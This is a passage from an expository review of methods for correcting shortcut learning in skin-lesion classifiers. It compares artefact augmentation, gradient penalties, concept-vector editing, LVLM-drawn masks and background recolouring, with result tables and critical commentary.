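Cropping to the lesion, colour constancy and the removal of patched images in S²COPE are all meant to take a confound out of the data, whereas Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues add the artefact to more images. Their method, targeted data augmentation, first described in 2023, pastes frames or rulers onto benign and malignant training images at random, so that the artefact becomes a poor guide to the diagnosis.

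Pasting frames onto images at random weakens the shortcut but does not quite remove it. In the group's hand counts, frames were on 5.2% of benign images and 26.1% of malignant ones, a ratio of 5. If the program adds a frame to a random half of all images, the shares become 52.6% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.2. However, the absence of a frame still multiplies the odds of malignancy by 0.78, as it did before, because the program adds frames to the same fraction of unframed images in both classes.

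The researchers trained three types of network on ISIC images for five passes through the data, treating frames and rulers separately. They used six kinds of frame for training and five others for testing, so a network could not do well by memorising particular frames. They used counterfactual bias insertion to count how many of roughly 7,530 test images had their predicted diagnosis change. The table compares ordinary training with pasting at a rate of 50%, which they found generally worked best. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

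| Network and artefact | Switches, before | Switches, after | F1 on ordinary images, before | F1 on ordinary images, after | F1 with artefact, before | F1 with artefact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, frame | 1,929 | 50 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 51.9% | 87.1% |
| EfficientNet-B2, frame | 504 | 310 | 86.6% | 79.1% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| Vision transformer, frame | 5,014 | 161 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 32.2% | 86.9% |
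| DenseNet121, ruler | 142 | 92 | 89.6% | 88.9% | 84.8% | 88.6% |
| EfficientNet-B2, ruler | 173 | 157 | 87.9% | 89.0% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Vision transformer, ruler | 189 | 37 | 88.9% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 80.2% |

The treatment worked very well on frames for DenseNet121 and the vision transformer. Both networks had relied heavily on frames, and the treatment nearly eliminated that reliance without reducing their accuracy on ordinary images. This also supports the earlier finding that frames were a shortcut.

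Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the loss in performance from the method as negligible, but two rows of the table contradict that. EfficientNet-B2 did no better on framed images after the treatment, and the gap between framed and ordinary images narrowed because its score on ordinary images fell. Pasting frames at a rate of 25% worked better for this network, with scores of 83.2% on ordinary images and 78.6% on framed ones. The vision transformer treated for rulers would look like a success if we only counted switched diagnoses, because it switched fewer, but it scored 7 points lower on images with rulers than the untreated network did.

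Losing the help of a shortcut probably doesn't explain these drawbacks. DenseNet121 scored just as well on ordinary images without the frame shortcut, and the untreated vision transformer hardly relied on rulers. Chance differences between training runs may partly explain them. In the group's 2022 paper, an untreated EfficientNet-B2 changed only 129 diagnoses on average when the researchers added frames, compared with 504 here. Repeating each training run several times would show how much of each change came from the treatment.

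### Penalising the shortcut

Right for the Right Reasons, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong answers:

total penalty = −log p + λ · Σ (mᵢ · gᵢ)²

In the second term, gᵢ is how fast the logarithm of the network's output changes with pixel i. The mask value mᵢ is 1 for artefact pixels and 0 for all others, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose an image has four pixels with gradients of 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and a ruler covers the last two. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. Training lowers it by making the output less sensitive to the ruler's pixels. The lesion's pixels don't add to the penalty.

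Someone has to outline the artefact in every image that the penalty uses. The outlines that Wegley and colleagues drew could be used for the ISIC 2019 images. A colour cast has no outline, so this method can't correct for it.

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) needs only a yes-or-no label for each image. It uses the labels to find a concept vector h for the artefact in one layer of the network. One version, RR-ClArC, penalises the network during further training if its output changes when the activations move along h:

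penalty = (g · h)²

where g now lists how fast the output changes with each activation. Because h doesn't refer to any place in the picture, this version can treat a change in colour or brightness as well as a ruler.

### Editing the activations

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) requires no further training. Each time the network processes an image, a program subtracts part of the concept vector from the activations:

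new activations = a − c · h

The program can choose c so that the image's score for the artefact matches the average for clean images. In the earlier example, h was (0.8, 0.6, 0) and an image with activations (2, 1, 5) had a ruler score of 2.2. If clean images average 0.7, the program subtracts 1.5 times h, leaving (0.8, 0.1, 5), which has a score of 0.7.

A valid sign of disease may also depend on the activations that the program changes. Pahde and colleagues give the example of a network that represents colour patterns in lesions together with natural variation in skin tone, so that suppressing one would damage the other. A reactive version, rP-ClArC, limits this harm by making the change only for images that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the artefact.

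### Results by network and artefact

Pahde and colleagues compared these methods on their ISIC 2019 networks, which they had trained with an artificial microscope lens on some of the melanomas. The shortcut was strong. Adding the lens to every test image made the untreated networks label 85% to 88% of the other lesions as melanoma, up from 2% to 4%. The table gives accuracy across the eight diagnoses, on images without the lens and on the same images with it:

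| Correction | VGG16, no lens | VGG16, lens | ResNet50, no lens | ResNet50, lens | Vision transformer, no lens | Vision transformer, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 25% | 87% | 28% | 81% | 27% |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 82% | 73% | 84% | 51% | 77% | 59% |
| RR-ClArC | 82% | 64% | 86% | 76% | 81% | 31% |
| P-ClArC | 42% | 58% | 82% | 59% | 81% | 30% |
| rP-ClArC | 84% | 59% | 87% | 60% | 81% | 30% |

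Right for the Right Reasons worked best for VGG16 and the vision transformer, while RR-ClArC worked best for ResNet50. Even in the best results, accuracy was 9 to 18 points lower on images with the lens than on images without it.

P-ClArC halved VGG16's accuracy on images without the lens, the clearest case of harm to valid features. In the other tests of VGG16 and ResNet50, including those on other kinds of medical image, it lowered accuracy by between 5 and 19 points. The reactive version kept accuracy within a point of the untreated network's, but did little better than P-ClArC on images with the lens. Pahde and colleagues explain that editing a network after training can suppress a shortcut but doesn't let the network learn a better way to reach the diagnosis.

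A correction needs a test that does not rely on the concept vector used to make it. RR-ClArC reduced the vision transformer's sensitivity to the lens concept, as measured with that vector, from 1.47 to 0. That result alone would suggest complete success, yet accuracy on images with the lens rose only from 27% to 31%. The network presumably still used the lens through activations that the vector did not capture.

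The researchers also planted a timestamp in pictures of the digestive tract and extra brightness in chest X-rays. These are the accuracies with the artefact on every test image:

| Artefact and correction | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, none | 67% | 62% | 42% |
| Timestamp, Right for the Right Reasons | 96% | 82% | 54% |
| Timestamp, RR-ClArC | 95% | 96% | 42% |
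| Brightness, none | 53% | 44% | 25% |
| Brightness, RR-ClArC | 82% | 79% | 31% |
| Brightness, P-ClArC | 78% | 76% | 32% |

The brightness results matter most for dermatology because they come closest to testing a colour cast. RR-ClArC brought VGG16 and ResNet50 close to their normal accuracy without reducing their accuracy on ordinary X-rays. A colour cast could be harder to correct, since the colour of a lesion is evidence of disease.

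Pahde and colleagues corrected only for artefacts that they had planted. They also found rulers, plasters, ink and reflections in the real images, but they did not test whether correcting for them would make the networks more reliable.

### Letting a model draw the masks

Outlining artefacts by hand is slow, so Pahde and colleagues also tried Right for the Right Reasons with masks made automatically from concept-vector heat maps. When the lens was on every image, VGG16 reached 73% accuracy with either these masks or masks of the true lens area, even though the heat maps overlapped poorly with that area. ResNet50 reached 43% with the automatic masks and 51% with the true ones.

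In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2026), Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues use a large multimodal model to decide which areas to mask. The method has four steps:

1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to produce confident answers.
2. Make an attribution map for each image and divide the areas that support the diagnosis into regions, seven in the skin experiment.
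3. Give the image, the regions and a short description of each diagnosis to GPT-4o, which judges whether each region is relevant.
4. Combine the irrelevant regions into a mask and train the classifier further with Right for the Right Reasons.

They tested this on ISIC images with coloured patches. Half of the 1,800 benign training images had patches, but only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones did. On average over seven training runs, the corrected ResNet50 classifier was significantly more accurate on its worst group, the malignant lesions with patches, and just as accurate overall. Training on equal numbers of images from each group also improved accuracy on the worst group but reduced overall accuracy.

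This is useful evidence about a real confound, and nobody had to label which images contained patches. However, GPT-4o marked every region outside the lesion as irrelevant, whether or not it contained a patch. Koebler and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it can also remove the influence of shadows and reflections that nobody has noticed. But it means the improvement doesn't confirm that patches in particular were the problem. The method also can't correct for a reflection on the lesion or a colour cast, because the mask would have to cover the lesion.

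On knee X-rays with hospital tags, the worst group's accuracy improved more when the multimodal model's verdicts were more accurate. It rose by 9 percentage points with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, whose verdicts were correct 42% of the time, by 16 points with GPT-4o (87% correct), and by 20 points with GPT-5 (100% correct).

### Seven artefacts at once

These results are better than those in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, which concluded in 2020 that correction methods were not ready for skin images. The researchers labelled dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. They built "trap sets", in which the artefacts were associated with one diagnosis in the training images and the opposite diagnosis in the test images.

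They tried Learning Not to Learn, which trains a small classifier for each artefact to recognise it from the network's internal features, while adjusting those features to make the artefact harder to recognise. The goal is to make the artefact undetectable from the features, which is stricter than stopping the network from relying on it.

ResNet18 was the only network design tested both with and without the method. With the method, its AUC on the trap set rose from 0.45, slightly worse than chance, to only about chance, at 0.51. On the Atlas, its AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.76 for dermoscopic images and from 0.66 to 0.68 for clinical ones. Replacing everything outside the lesion with an average background did better on the trap set (0.62) but slightly worse on the dermoscopic Atlas images (0.71).

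The later results overturn the 2020 conclusion for a single visible artefact the developer already knows about. Frames and coloured patches are real examples, and in some networks correcting for them reduced accuracy little or not at all. The later studies did not repeat the harder 2020 test, which used seven artefacts at once and reversed their links to the diagnosis. The 2020 researchers also found that each artefact correlated only modestly with malignancy in the original images. They thought subtle differences in equipment or procedure were a more likely source of bias than a combination of weak visible cues. Correcting for the seven artefacts would not remove those differences.

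### Recolouring the skin around the lesion

*CAMEO*, published in September 2026, applies the idea of random insertion to skin tone. The method uses two kinds of attribution map to estimate where the lesion is, then keeps that area unchanged and replaces the surrounding skin with textured artificial skin in one of six Fitzpatrick tones. The researchers treated benign and malignant images alike so that the new background carried no information about the diagnosis.

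They first checked the maps by adding noise too faint to see and making the maps again. About a quarter of the maps changed substantially. Images with unstable maps received two recoloured versions instead of one, from a wider range of tones. The networks learned from 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions in HAM10000:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 342 ordinary images | 84.8% | 83.6% |
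| Diagnoses that changed with the background tone | 19.8% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy, 100 real images of darker skin | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| AUC, 63 of those 100 that resemble HAM10000 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

After treatment, the network's diagnoses were much less sensitive to artificial changes in background, and its small loss of accuracy on ordinary images could be due to chance. But it got only two more of the 100 real images of darker skin right, and the accuracy gap between these and the ordinary images narrowed only from 20.8 to 17.6 percentage points. On the 63 images most like the training data, the treated network ranked lesions less well, though the estimate is imprecise because there are so few images. An untreated network trained on all available HAM10000 images, instead of equal numbers from each class, got 82% of the 100 images right, although it did worse on the ordinary images (74.3%).

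The large drop in changed diagnoses has at least two explanations. The treated network may have learned to ignore skin tone, or it may have adapted to lesions pasted onto artificial backgrounds. The researchers' comparisons do not rule out the second explanation. On test images with replaced backgrounds, training on the recoloured images gave an accuracy of 81.0%, and training on random backgrounds that did not imitate skin tones gave 81.6%. A method that discouraged the network from using the brightness of the image border, without training it on any pasted lesions, gave only 73.4%, about the same as no treatment.

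The estimated lesion areas were also inaccurate, with an average intersection over union of 0.42 against outlines drawn by dermatologists. A simple brightness threshold scored 0.55. Some recoloured images must therefore have lost part of the lesion, which may explain some of the changed diagnoses before treatment.

The researchers acknowledge that the benefit doesn't depend on realistic skin tones, so it can't confirm that skin tone was the original shortcut. Because HAM10000 seems to contain no dark skin, the untreated network was probably just reacting to unfamiliar backgrounds. The researchers also stopped grouping their test images by ITA because shadows, hair or dark lesions were often misclassified as dark skin. A convincing test of the correction would need more photographs of real dark skin, with skin tone recorded in person.
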